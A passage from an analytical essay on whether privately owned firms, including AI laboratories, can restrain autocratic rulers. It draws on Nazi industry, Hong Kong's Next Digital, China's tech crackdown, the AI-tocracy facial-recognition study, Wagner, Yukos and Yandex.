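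Executives' own words support him. In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry raise its export earnings by a billion Reichsmarks, and threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize businesses that fell short. Notes on an industry meeting that month, apparently written by the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, warn that expropriation would be unavoidable if the industrialists gave the state cause to call their performance unsatisfactory.

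According to Hayes, German firms feared that the regime would set up a competitor more than they feared nationalisation. When IG Farben was slow to expand its production of synthetic fibres in the 1930s, five new regional companies with partly public funding did it instead. A firm could decline a contract in such a case, but it couldn't stop the regime from getting the fibres.

Hayes also looked at projects that firms wanted and the state blocked. In early 1939 Degussa, a chemical company, applied to build new plants for metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two of its core products. The official in charge of the chemical industry withheld building permits and materials until 1942. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in both products to companies he favoured. So firms were freer to refuse what the state wanted than to make other investments of their own choosing.

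The state could also influence companies from inside. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of Degussa and IG Farben tried to cut spending on new plants because the companies were running out of cash. They failed, partly because division heads had allied with the ministries paying for the expansion. The chairmen no longer controlled their companies' investments, even though nobody had taken the companies over.

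Hayes concludes that whatever freedom firms had over their products "existed at the pleasure of the regime". Schanetzky writes in *Big Steel and World War II* that the scope of corporate freedom is still controversial, although recent studies have found less coercion than people often assumed.

Buchheim and Scherner hold that German firms could have refused a good deal but usually didn't want to, while Hayes holds that many wanted to refuse but were afraid. The difference matters less for pluralism than one might expect, because on either account the firms' freedom did little to limit the regime's aims. Firms obtained better terms, avoided some projects and delayed others, and each delay may have been a real setback for a government in a hurry. But Germany still rearmed and went to war, and IG Farben built a synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz, a site the state had insisted on.

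This is good evidence for the weak claim but not for the strong one. If private property did make firms more efficient, ownership made a difference, though one that helped the regime. The case is also extreme. Rearmament was one of Hitler's main aims, and democracies direct industry in wartime too, so it is weaker evidence about disputes over things a ruler wants only moderately.

### How Hong Kong closed Next Digital

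Most German industrialists never tried to oppose the regime in public, but Jimmy Lai opposed his rulers through a company that was private by any definition. After making his fortune in clothing, in 1995 he launched *Apple Daily*, a Hong Kong newspaper that mixed scandal with support for democracy. Its parent company, later named Next Digital, was listed on the stock exchange, and he owned about 71% of it.

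*Apple Daily*'s independence had political effects for years. In 2003 the Hong Kong government proposed a national security law, and the newspaper urged its readers to march against it on 1 July. About half a million people marched, a pro-business party withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill. The newspaper was only one of many causes, but Beijing plainly wanted a national security law, and private media helped to delay one for 17 years.

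Beijing itself then imposed a national security law, which took effect on 30 June 2020. The law made separatism, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign countries crimes, and covered every institution in the city. Most business owners were already complying with Beijing's wishes. Nearly all of Hong Kong's tycoons signed a statement supporting the law before its text was public, according to Pearson and colleagues.

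On 10 August 2020 about 200 police officers searched Next Digital's offices and arrested Lai and several executives. Supporters bought so many of the company's shares that the price rose more than tenfold in two days. In December prosecutors charged Lai with colluding with foreign forces. He has been in custody since the end of that month, but the newspaper went on publishing without him.

On 14 May 2021 the secretary for security froze Lai's shares under rules that implement the new law. He still owned them but could no longer do anything with them. Next Digital said it had enough money to continue for about 18 months. On 17 June some 500 police officers searched the offices again and arrested five executives, citing more than 30 articles that police said had called for foreign sanctions. The authorities also froze HK$18 million belonging to three of the group's companies. Without access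 to its money, the newspaper couldn't pay its staff and suppliers, and it printed its last edition, of a million copies, on 24 June. The directors resigned in September. Later that month the financial secretary asked a court to wind up the company in the public interest, and the court did so on 15 December 2021. Lai was convicted of collusion four years later.

A majority shareholding, a stock exchange listing and money in the bank did not protect Next Digital once officials could arrest its managers and freeze its accounts. The government never had to buy or confiscate the company. This case strongly supports the weak claim.

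However, Next Digital had more than permission to operate until 2020, because Hong Kong's courts and laws protected it. Beijing had promised to leave those courts and laws alone for 50 years after Britain handed the city back in 1997. To remove that protection, Beijing had to pass a new law, and the United States sanctioned senior officials in response. The case shows how little private ownership protects a firm when the courts do not, which is the normal situation in mainland China.

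RTHK, the city's public broadcaster, is a useful comparison. It was a government department, but its charter promised editorial independence, and its journalists had angered officials with their coverage of the 2019 protests. In March 2021 the government replaced its head with a career civil servant who had no broadcasting experience, and he soon began to pull programmes. RTHK stayed on the air and became much friendlier to the government.

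Critical journalism disappeared at both outlets within about a year of the new law, so private ownership didn't save it. But the government could bring RTHK into line with an appointment, while Next Digital took two large police operations, several arrests and a freeze on the company's assets, and its newspaper closed. That outcome was enough if the government only wanted to silence the paper, but a ruler who did the same to an AI laboratory would lose the working laboratory he wanted to control.

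### When overruling is expensive

Defenders of private firms can use this difference to answer the permission argument. They can accept that the ruler is able to overrule any firm, but point out that he has reason not to when doing so would harm his own interests. This applies Dahl's point about the cost of suppression to a single dispute. Suppose the ruler gains *V* by getting his way and loses *C* by forcing the firm to comply. He will overrule it only if *V* is greater than *C*. If *V* is smaller, the firm gets to decide even though he minds, so it is misleading to call that permission.

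On this account, ownership matters in disputes where *V* lies between the cost of overruling a state body and the cost of overruling a private firm. Under the strong claim, the two costs are always the same, but the comparison with RTHK suggests they aren't. Under the weak claim, *V* is higher than both in a crisis. That may well be true, but it leaves open how many disputes are crises in this sense.

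According to Pearson and colleagues, the Chinese state depends on private firms for jobs, growth and investment, which suggests that these firms are often hard to overrule. They call the dependence reciprocal and think it limits what the party can do. Milhaupt and Zheng's evidence suggests that private firms may nevertheless be only slightly harder to overrule than state companies, which can also resist. A ruler might even find some private firms easier to deal with, if their owners have more to lose than a state manager does.

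Even if a ruler finds it hard to coerce firms at first, it may become much easier over time. If Hayes is right, each time the Nazis made an example of one firm, the next was less inclined to resist. Chinese founders have seen what happened to other founders, so they probably need less pressure to comply now than they did in 2019.

It also matters who a badly run takeover would hurt. In 1939 the Nazis carried out one of their threats and appointed a commissioner to run the coal industry. He was incompetent, and the head of the Hermann-Göring-Werke pushed him aside two years later. Hayes thinks this episode frightened the mine owners and gave them another reason to cooperate, because the mines he had mismanaged were theirs, though it also seems like a reason for the regime to hesitate before taking over anything else.

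## The view that private firms strengthen the ruler

If private property made German companies more efficient, as the Nazi regime believed, it helped Germany to rearm. People who hold the third view of captured firms think this is the usual pattern. They agree that private firms are separate from the state and have their own aims, but they think this separation helps the ruler. A firm seeking profit will sell him better tools than his officials could make, and its owner will support him as long as the profits continue. They also worry that if a private organisation becomes strong enough to defy the ruler, its leader may be no better than he is.

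### When business owners want democracy

Political scientists once expected capitalists to bring democracy, as some historians think they did in Western Europe. Bellin argues in *Contingent Democrats* (2000) that European capitalists opposed their kings because feudal rules got in the way of business. In countries that industrialised later, the state often helped business, so owners had less reason to want political change.

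In her account, owners become less enthusiastic about democracy as they depend more on the state and as they grow more afraid that poor people with votes would threaten their property. Owners depend on the state when their profits rest on favours that officials can withdraw, such as cheap credit, licences and protection from imports. Both dependence and fear were high among Indonesian business owners under Suharto. Officials gave contracts and credit to their friends and often ran companies themselves. Many Indonesians were poor, the Communist Party had nearly three million members by the mid-1960s, and most big businesspeople belonged to a Chinese minority that mobs repeatedly attacked. Business owners kept supporting the regime, and they remained wary of democracy even after the economic crisis of 1997–98 brought Suharto down.

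South Korea is a better test because the relationship between business and government changed there. For decades the government controlled credit and foreign currency, and business supported its authoritarian rulers. After the oil crisis of 1979 the government cut subsidised loans and opened protected markets, while fear of communism and of the poor declined. In 1986–87 the main business federation adopted a political agenda independent of the ruling party. In 1991 Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai, set up his own party, which won 17% of the vote in the 1992 general election.

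When the two factors conflict, dependence seems to matter more. Bellin classes Mexican industrialists of the 1970s, who were fearful but fairly independent, as leaning towards democracy. She classes Saudi industrialists, who were dependent but had little to fear, as ambivalent. She concedes that ten cases are too few to settle a theory with four variables (two for business and two for organised labour), and that choosing cases by their outcome may have biased the result. Timing also complicates the Korean case, because Chung took his boldest step after competitive elections returned in 1987, when opposing the government had become much safer.

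If Bellin is right, the founder of a captured AI company is unlikely to support democracy. He needs the state's permission to release his models and perhaps to travel. If the ruler regards AI as a priority, the state is also unlikely to make the kind of cut in support that changed business owners' minds in Korea.

### What Chinese entrepreneurs told researchers

The best evidence on business owners in China comes from surveys in the 2000s. In *Allies of the State* (2010), Chen and Dickson report on a survey of more than 2,000 entrepreneurs in five coastal provinces, which had over 70% of the country's private enterprises. According to a 2009 article with the same title, the sample was representative and the fieldwork took place in late 2006 and early 2007. The entrepreneurs tended to support the party-state and prefer the status quo, and Chen and Dickson conclude that these entrepreneurs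 are unlikely to bring about democracy.

One of the results fits Bellin's theory badly. An owner's values predicted support for the regime far better than party membership or ties to the state did, and opinions of the government's policies also mattered. If dependence makes owners loyal, party members and owners with close ties to officials should have been the most loyal. Bellin could still be right, because all of these owners may have depended on the state so heavily that the differences between them made little difference to their loyalty. But the result suggests that the party can't secure loyalty through membership alone, and that support could fall if its policies went wrong.

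In *Capitalism without democracy*, Tsai (2007) drew on hundreds of interviews and a nationwide survey, and also found that entrepreneurs were not agitating for democracy. Most were working eighteen-hour days to stay in business. In *Authoritarian Durability in China*, a blog post summarising Tsai's findings, Orton (2021) adds that most worried democracy would make their property less secure. The few democrats Tsai met felt that the system had deeply wronged them. Entrepreneurs did not even lobby for legal protection of private property, which the party granted for its own reasons.

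The surveys probably overstate support somewhat, because people who dislike the government may not admit it to a stranger. In a review of Chen and Dickson's book, Guiheux (2012) complains that it relies only on quantitative data and includes too little from the entrepreneurs themselves. Tsai's interviews partly fill this gap. Entrepreneurs also differ from one another. *Chinese Entrepreneurs, the Party-state and Gender* finds that women who run businesses outside the party have "considerable potential autonomy", though this does not amount to opposition. All of the survey data also predate the crackdown on technology platforms, which gave some very rich people a reason to feel wronged.

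The surveys are good evidence that Chinese business owners were not a potential democratic opposition. But owners who don't help democrats may not be especially useful to the ruler either, and the third view is right only if they are useful to him.

### AI-tocracy

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, present the most direct evidence that private firms strengthen the ruler. They studied facial recognition in China to find out whether AI companies and the regime strengthen each other. In their account, unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI suppresses further unrest, and the contracts help the companies develop more AI, which the police can then buy.

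They put together three kinds of data:

- A global database of news reports gave them 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, which it classes as protests, demands or threats.
- From nearly three million government contracts between 2013 and 2019, they picked out 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.
- Official software registrations showed what 7,837 such companies had produced, and news reports and company announcements showed 176 export deals.

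They also found that unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, was followed by more police purchases in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison allowed for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country at once.

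But this could be a coincidence, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for gadgets. So Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether people in a given city protest too, but it shouldn't by itself make the police buy software three months later. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest, and the researchers used only the unrest that those combinations predicted. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the method happens to divide the data, and the median over 100 different divisions was 0.24, closer to the simple estimate. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Forces that had bought AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked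 at desks.

The next step was to find out whether the technology worked. Comparing places with and without it would be misleading, because the police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned a lot of AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = *a* × AI stock + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI stock),

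with each quantity in standard deviations. They found that *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. So in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92, and with a stock one standard deviation higher it raised it by only 0.69, a quarter less. When the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least a half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that schools, banks or hospitals had bought. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run or technologically keen local governments. However, the weather was random and the stock of AI was not, so something else about the places that bought it may still explain part of the effect. The simplest version of the estimate is also only marginally significant.

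The study followed each company before and after its first contract with the police in a prefecture that had just had above-median unrest. Two years after the contract, the company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of them were for commercial customers. Companies that won such contracts had not been growing faster beforehand.

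They also compared these companies with others whose first contract, in an equally restless place, was with a public body other than the police. In the simplest comparison, the police contractors gained almost ten more products. The gap fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, although it remained significant when they used weather to predict the unrest. Adjusting for contract size may be too strict, since the money is one of the ways a contract helps. Police contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although only about 1% of such companies exported at all. Companies that never won a contract did not seem to suffer.

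The results also support the third view in another way. A ruler who relies on these companies has a reason to leave their owners alone, and Beraja and colleagues suggest that his continuing demand may make his promise not to expropriate them more credible. Defenders of private firms may be right that a ruler who needs a company must give it some room, but the company may get that room by being useful for repression.

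### What facial recognition can't show about language models

*AI-tocracy* compares companies before and after they receive a contract, or companies with different kinds of contract. It does not compare private companies with state ones, and it includes Hikvision, which is partly state-owned. A state laboratory that received the same money and video might have done as well. So the study shows that a company's innovation can help the ruler, but not whether private ownership makes the company more helpful.

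Beraja and colleagues don't think that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason China has developed AI. They acknowledge that new software products are usually small improvements rather than breakthroughs, and that growth in facial recognition may have come at the expense of other kinds of AI.

The results may not carry over to language models, for several reasons. The police have video of millions of faces that nobody else has, and a facial-recognition company can learn from it. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, which the police don't control in the same way. A language model company also has many customers besides the police. Public security contracts, for example, don't seem to have contributed much to DeepSeek's progress.

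It is also less clear that language models help a government to keep order, because protesters might find a chatbot useful, whereas they have little use for a camera that recognises faces. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI companies and governments strengthen or weaken each other. It includes the possibility that companies weaken a repressive government because generative AI could help people get around propaganda. But companies can also build models that refuse to discuss certain subjects, and the same technology can read private messages far faster than human censors can. These benefits to the government seem likely to outweigh the risks to it in a country where the state decides which models companies may release, but the contract data in *AI-tocracy* can't show whether they do, because they stop in 2019.

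### Whether autocracies give AI companies better data

A related argument is that autocracies offer private AI companies an advantage they couldn't get elsewhere. Project Syndicate's *Authoritarian Countries’ AI Advantage* attributes AI's rapid progress in China and the United Arab Emirates partly to their systems of government, which let companies train models on vast amounts of personal data. If so, a company would have a commercial reason to prefer autocracy, and the ruler would get better technology than a democratic government that respected privacy.

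The evidence for this is mixed. Beraja and colleagues found that companies with police contracts in places with unrest also wrote more software for handling large amounts of data, which suggests that the police had given them a lot of data. But Cheng and Lim found contracts that required companies to return or destroy the state's data. Both findings can be true, because a company may learn from data while it works on a project and keep the skill after it gives up the data.

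The argument is weaker for language models. Project Syndicate's leading example is the UAE's Falcon, whose developers trained it mainly on public web pages. Falcon is also an odd example of how autocracy helps private business, because it comes from a state institute. Personal data could matter more for products such as medical or financial AI.

Even if the advantage is real, it is a favour from the state. A company that relies on the ruler for its data can lose access to that data by annoying him, just as Korean companies could once lose their cheap loans. On Bellin's account, this dependence would make the owner more loyal to the ruler.

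Adding more private companies would not necessarily restrain the ruler. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems in six countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It finds that systems divided among many parties could serve authoritarian practices just as well as centralised ones, because when responsibility is spread between companies and agencies, it is hard to hold any of them to account. This probably matters most in democracies, where someone might otherwise have held them to account. In an autocracy, the courts would not have stopped the ruler anyway. But the finding still counts against the assumption that dividing a system among several suppliers will restrain whoever uses it.

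### How Wagner turned on the Russian state

This section has so far treated private firms as the ruler's obedient suppliers, but a firm could also become dangerous by growing strong enough to fight him. Singh and Reuel mention the British East India Company as an early example of a business with the powers of a state. It had its own army and collected taxes.

A recent example is the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had made his money in catering. Russian law prohibited mercenary companies, and for years Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner. This suited the Kremlin, which could use Wagner's men in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries while also denying any connection with them.

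After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state supplied Wagner with tanks and artillery, and let Prigozhin recruit convicts from prisons by promising them pardons after six months at the front. He later said that about 50,000 had joined. Vladimir Putin said that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, about US$1 billion, in the year to May 2023. So the state largely funded Wagner, but the group was private in that Prigozhin chose the commanders and the men took orders from him.

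On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry told all units like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Yevgeny Prigozhin's control of Wagner. He refused. On 23 June he accused the army of attacking Wagner's camps, and by the next morning his men had occupied the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don without serious resistance. A column drove towards Moscow, shot down several military aircraft on the way and, by Prigozhin's account, got within 200 kilometres of the capital. Putin called the mutiny treason, but that evening Prigozhin turned back. The president of Belarus had brokered a deal under which Prigozhin would move to Belarus and the state would drop the charges.

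Wagner then surrendered its heavy weapons to the army. On 23 August Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. Many Western officials suspect that Putin had them killed, which the Kremlin denies. Two days after the crash, Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear an oath to the state, and the defence ministry gradually took over much of Wagner's business in Africa. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister whom Prigozhin had wanted to remove, kept his job until May 2024.

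For most of its existence, Wagner looked like a captured firm. It did what the Kremlin wanted, and outsiders often treated it as an arm of the state. Delegating to Wagner became dangerous to Putin only when he and Prigozhin, who by then had an army, wanted different things.

### Rivalry and restraint

Wagner had a good deal of residual pluralism, since it could make its own decisions, refuse orders and, for one day, fight the government. But it is hard to see what most Russians would have gained if its mutiny had succeeded. Prigozhin had publicly approved of a video in which his men killed a deserter with a sledgehammer, and in May 2023 he suggested that Russia might need to live like North Korea for a few years to win the war. If he had replaced Putin, he would probably have had all the same powers.

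A private organisation can compete vigorously over who rules, or over how the spoils are divided, without restraining what any ruler can do to people. Such rivalry may leave the ruler's powers unchanged.

The way a rival competes matters more here than his motives. Chung Ju-yung may have been as ambitious as Prigozhin, but he ran for president of South Korea, lost, and left in place an electoral system that could remove the next president. An autocracy by definition has no such system, so a rival there has to use force or intrigue, and if he wins he has no obvious reason to limit his own power. Leaders of an AI laboratory who used AGI to seize power themselves would have no obvious reason to limit theirs either.

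Defenders of pluralism can reply that self-interested rivals are still worth having. The English barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 mainly wanted to protect themselves, yet some of the limits they won later protected other people. A ruler who can't defeat his rivals has to bargain with them and keep some of his promises, and his victims may find protection with those rivals. In *Stalled Democracy*, Bellin finds a more peaceful example in Tunisia, where some government schemes to encourage private industry left both business and labour better able to defend their interests. This can weaken the state's power to command, even if the country never becomes a democracy.

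On this view, a stalemate between two strongmen is better than rule by one whom nobody can remove. That seems right if the alternative is a ruler with total and permanent control, because a stalemate at least leaves room for something better later. It is less clear if the alternative is an ordinary dictator, since a stalemate between armed rivals can turn into a civil war.

The reply also holds only if the rivals stay in balance. Prigozhin did widen public debate slightly for some months. He accused the generals of incompetence and corruption, and on the eve of the mutiny he said that the official reasons for invading Ukraine were false, when other Russians had gone to prison for criticising the war. But after he lost, Putin had fewer armed men outside the army's command than before. If a rival frightens the ruler and then loses, the country may end up with less pluralism than it had at the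 start.

Competition between companies does not create this sort of balance by itself either. Thousands of facial-recognition companies compete in China, but the police are among their customers, so the competition gives the police better software. AI laboratories competing for the ruler's contracts would restrain him no more than competing arms manufacturers do. They could prevent him from gaining total control only if at least one could withhold its technology from him, or use it against him, and survive his response.

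## What it costs a ruler to take over a firm

If a laboratory withheld its technology from the ruler, he might respond by taking over the laboratory. The earlier comparison of *V* and *C* covered a single dispute. A takeover also settles every later dispute, because the state then makes the firm's decisions, but it may destroy what the ruler wanted.

Call the value of the added control *G*. Against it the ruler has to set the losses from staff who leave (*S*), from investors who take fright (*I*) and from foreign retaliation (*F*). He has reason to take the firm over when

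*G* > *S* + *I* + *F*.

*G* includes only the control the ruler gains beyond what he already has by giving orders. If he can get most of what he wants with a phone call, *G* is small, however much he cares about the firm's work.

Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units. Taking over a laboratory would give the ruler extra control worth 25. He would lose 30 because engineers would leave and 20 because investors would be frightened, and no foreign government would react. The losses total 50, so he leaves the laboratory private. Calming the investors would not change his mind, because the loss from engineers leaving would alone exceed 25. But if he banned the engineers from travelling abroad and told other companies not to hire them, he might cut that loss to 4. The losses would then total 24, and a takeover would be worthwhile. AI that could do the engineers' work might have the same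 effect.

A firm can stay private because its staff would walk out if the ruler took it over, or because it is already so obedient that he would gain almost nothing by running it himself. Only the first reason gives the firm any bargaining power.

The ruler also counts only the losses that reach him. Shareholders may lose a fortune in a takeover while he loses very little, especially if they are foreigners. He has to guess all these numbers beforehand, so he may seize a firm and regret it.

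### The halted Ant listing

China's crackdown on its internet platforms is the best-documented case of an autocrat frightening investors in private technology companies. It began with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was preparing to sell about US$37 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The listing would have been the largest ever. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and in November the authorities called off the listing at the last minute. Later that month they summoned 27 internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, and lectured them about monopolistic practices (Zhang, *A timeline of China’s 32-month Big Tech crackdown*).

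Harsher measures followed. The antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and put it through three years of "rectification", according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. Regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. In July 2021 the government ordered online tutoring companies to become non-profits.

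Ant itself stayed private, but Ma lost control of it. He had controlled two partnerships that together held more than half of Ant's shares. Alibaba reported in a stock exchange filing, *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders’ Voting Structure* (2023), that ten people, including Ma, would share control of the partnerships and that no shareholder would control Ant. Nobody's financial stake changed. Ma's share of the votes fell from 53.46% to 6.208%, according to Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops*.

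So the crackdown was a set of very harsh orders, not a takeover. The state decided what businesses the platforms could be in, and Ant no longer has an owner who could lead it in a quarrel with the government, but managers still run the companies. Taking over Alibaba or Tencent would probably have caused larger losses than the crackdown did. The episode also suggests that *G* was small, since the government got so much without a takeover.

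### What the crackdown cost

On 10 November 2020 Chinese regulators published draft antitrust rules for internet platforms, and Chinese technology shares lost more than US$200 billion in two days, according to Fortune's *China’s clampdown on Internet industry has cost tech giants $200 billion* (2020). Investors were also selling technology shares in other countries that week, after Pfizer reported a successful trial of its Covid vaccine, so the rules probably caused only part of the fall.

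The best-known figure is much bigger. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost about US$1.1 trillion of market value between the halted listing and July 2023, and their share prices fell by 40% to 71%, according to Inquirer's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). That figure doesn't separate the effect of the crackdown from the effects of China's long Covid lockdowns, its property slump, and rising American interest rates, which hurt technology shares everywhere.

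Comparing private companies with state ones controls for anything that hurt all Chinese shares equally. Caixin's *Private Sector's Shrinking Share of China's Top Stocks* (2023) reports that private companies' share of the value of China's 100 largest listed firms fell from mid-2021 onward, reaching 42.8% by the end of 2022. But the comparison doesn't control for a worldwide fall in technology shares, which would not have hurt the banks and oil companies among the large state firms.

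A better estimate comes from venture capital. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, studies the effect of the antitrust guidelines for platforms that took effect in February 2021. It compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and four other platforms had been heavily involved with 127 in which they had not. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the guidelines reduced monthly investments in the first group by 22.66% relative to the second, and the number of new firms by 17.37%. Most of the decline in investment was in early-stage funding. Investors had become more cautious and did not seem to be moving their money abroad. Founders also became less likely to copy the platforms' business models.

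The estimate probably captures more than the effect of the guidelines, because the Didi investigation and other measures hit many of the same industries within months. This matters little here, because the cost of frightening investors depends on the whole crackdown. As a measure of the loss to the whole economy, the estimate could be too low, if investors in the other 127 industries were also frightened, or too high, if some of the money moved into those industries. Beijing may also have welcomed a shift in investment from shopping apps to semiconductors.

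Rong and colleagues point out that privacy laws in Europe and California have had similar effects. So investors may dislike uncertain rules wherever they come from, and may not punish an autocrat more than a democratic government for imposing them.

Much of the cost of disciplining one company falls on others, such as the start-ups that never got funded even though they had offended no one. A ruler who cares about growth therefore has reason to be careful even with a firm he dislikes. But his own loss was far smaller than the US$1.1 trillion. Shareholders, many of them foreign, bore that loss. He lost whatever investment, jobs and tax revenue the companies would otherwise have produced, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

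### Whether the retreat shows a limit on power

By July 2023 Beijing was easing its campaign against the platforms. The central bank announced that they had fixed most of the main problems in their financial businesses, and the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contributions to innovation. A fine of nearly US$1 billion on Ant that month seemed to mark the end of the campaign. In August 2024 the antitrust regulator declared Alibaba's rectification complete. Xi Jinping promised private companies his support at a meeting in Beijing on 17 February 2025, and the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April. Xinhua's *China adopts law dedicated to promoting private sector* (2025) calls it the country's first fundamental law on the private sector.

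If the retreat showed a limit on the ruler's power, a second crackdown should now be harder than the first. Some clauses in the law might provide such a limit. New rules that affect private businesses can't apply retroactively, government bodies can't impose unlawful fees and fines on them, and officials who break the law in dealing with them face personal penalties.

But Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, finds that the law mostly repeats provisions of earlier laws, which officials had often ignored. Firms can sue but rarely want to, because they need to stay on good terms with their regulators. The second draft would have made governments report regularly to people's congresses on what they had done for private business, but legislators dropped that provision without explanation. The law also promises no compensation when a general change of policy destroys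 a business, as the tutoring order did. China has promised foreign investors this kind of compensation in more than 150 bilateral agreements, so a foreign shareholder has better formal protection than a Chinese founder.

Article 2 also requires that efforts to promote the private economy follow the Communist Party's leadership. The Diplomat (2025) points to this clause and to reports that the government had pressed JD.com to buy goods from struggling exporters and sell them at home. Shanghai Municipality (2026) repeated the party leadership requirement in its own regulations under the law.

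The retreat therefore looks much more like a change of policy than a limit on power. By 2023 Ma had given up control, Alibaba had paid its fine and Ant had restructured, so the government already had most of what it wanted. No company had forced it to stop. The losses probably did influence the decision, because the economy was much weaker by then and officials wanted private firms to invest and hire. But the losses gave firms very little to bargain with, because each investor and founder had separately decided to risk less money, and none of them could offer to reverse that decision in exchange for concessions. Any protection firms got from the government's concern about losses would also disappear if growth recovered or the ruler came to care more about something else.

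A ruler who relaxes his grip whenever he needs growth seems to be constrained in practice, whatever the law allows, and officials who oppose the next crackdown can now point to what the last one did to start-ups. But the government changed course only after more than two years of falling share prices and lower investment, and a ruler could do a great deal with AGI in that time.

### How confidence affects control of AI

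A 2025 account from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds the same alternation in China's AI policy. Its authors argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and needs growth, and tightens it when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020 China was trying to catch up, so it offered AI companies money and very little regulation.
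- From 2020 to late 2022 Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and the government cracked down on platforms and regulated recommendation algorithms.
- From late 2022 to early 2025 the government loosened again. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.
- Since early 2025 DeepSeek's success has restored confidence in the technology, but the economy has stayed weak.

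In the third period, companies got a rule changed. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and everything their models produced, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The main change since the crackdown was that the government needed the companies more.

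This account fits the takeover condition well. A confident ruler expects to lose less by upsetting engineers and investors, so he estimates *S* and *I* to be lower, whether or not he is right. In 2021, China's ruler apparently overestimated how far ahead Chinese AI was.

But this account rests on only four periods, and the paper infers Beijing's confidence partly from how Beijing behaved, which makes the pattern easier to find. Technology and growth also moved together until 2025, so nobody can tell which mattered more. They have since diverged, and the paper acknowledges that its account doesn't predict what Beijing will do now.

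There are reported signs that the state is tightening control over DeepSeek. Officials in its home province, Zhejiang, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had information that might count as state secrets. The recruiting ban helps DeepSeek by keeping its team together. But these restrictions also lower the cost of taking the company over, because engineers who can neither emigrate nor join a competitor have little choice but to stay. They might still put in less effort, so that cost, *S*, would not fall to zero.

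If Carnegie's account is right, success may not make a laboratory safer from the ruler, because he would presumably be most confident just after one of his country's laboratories had built AGI. He would also have more to lose by driving its staff away, but only if he still thought he needed them.

### Yukos and Yandex

Yukos and Yandex are two private Russian companies that changed hands. Police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, in October 2003. The state auctioned off the company's main production business over tax claims in December 2004, and state-owned Rosneft soon acquired it, but Yukos itself was not fully wound up until November 2007. Its shareholders lost nearly everything. *Is Political Risk Company-Specific?*, an event study, found that Yukos's shares fell on news of charges against its managers even when the charges had no formal connection with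 the company, and that other private firms' shares reacted more if those firms disclosed little about themselves. The break-up of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, was quicker and less violent. The board of its Dutch parent decided to restructure in November 2022, agreed to sell the Russian business in February 2024, and completed the sale that July, about 20 months after the decision to restructure. The stock market had valued the group at 918 billion roubles, but the business sold for 475 billion because Russia requires foreigners who sell assets there to accept a discount of at least 50%, as Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* explains.

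In both cases the owners lost far more than the ruler did. Yukos's oil stayed in the ground whoever owned the company, so *S* was low. Yandex depended much more on its engineers. According to RTTNews, the managers of its Russian businesses led the group that bought it, which probably helped to keep the staff. Yandex is also a doubtful example of a takeover, because the state dictated the terms of the sale but did not buy the company.

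Fear of foreign retaliation protected neither company. *The Limits of Global Property Rights* (Ganga and Kalyanpur) found no evidence that changes in Russian energy firms' right to sue governments under an international treaty affected the firms' political risk. Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already effectively split Yandex in two (The Moscow Times, 2024). After this retaliation, Moscow had little left to lose by pushing the foreigners out. *F* deters a ruler only while foreigners still have something to withdraw, so a ruler at war may lose little by taking over a firm.

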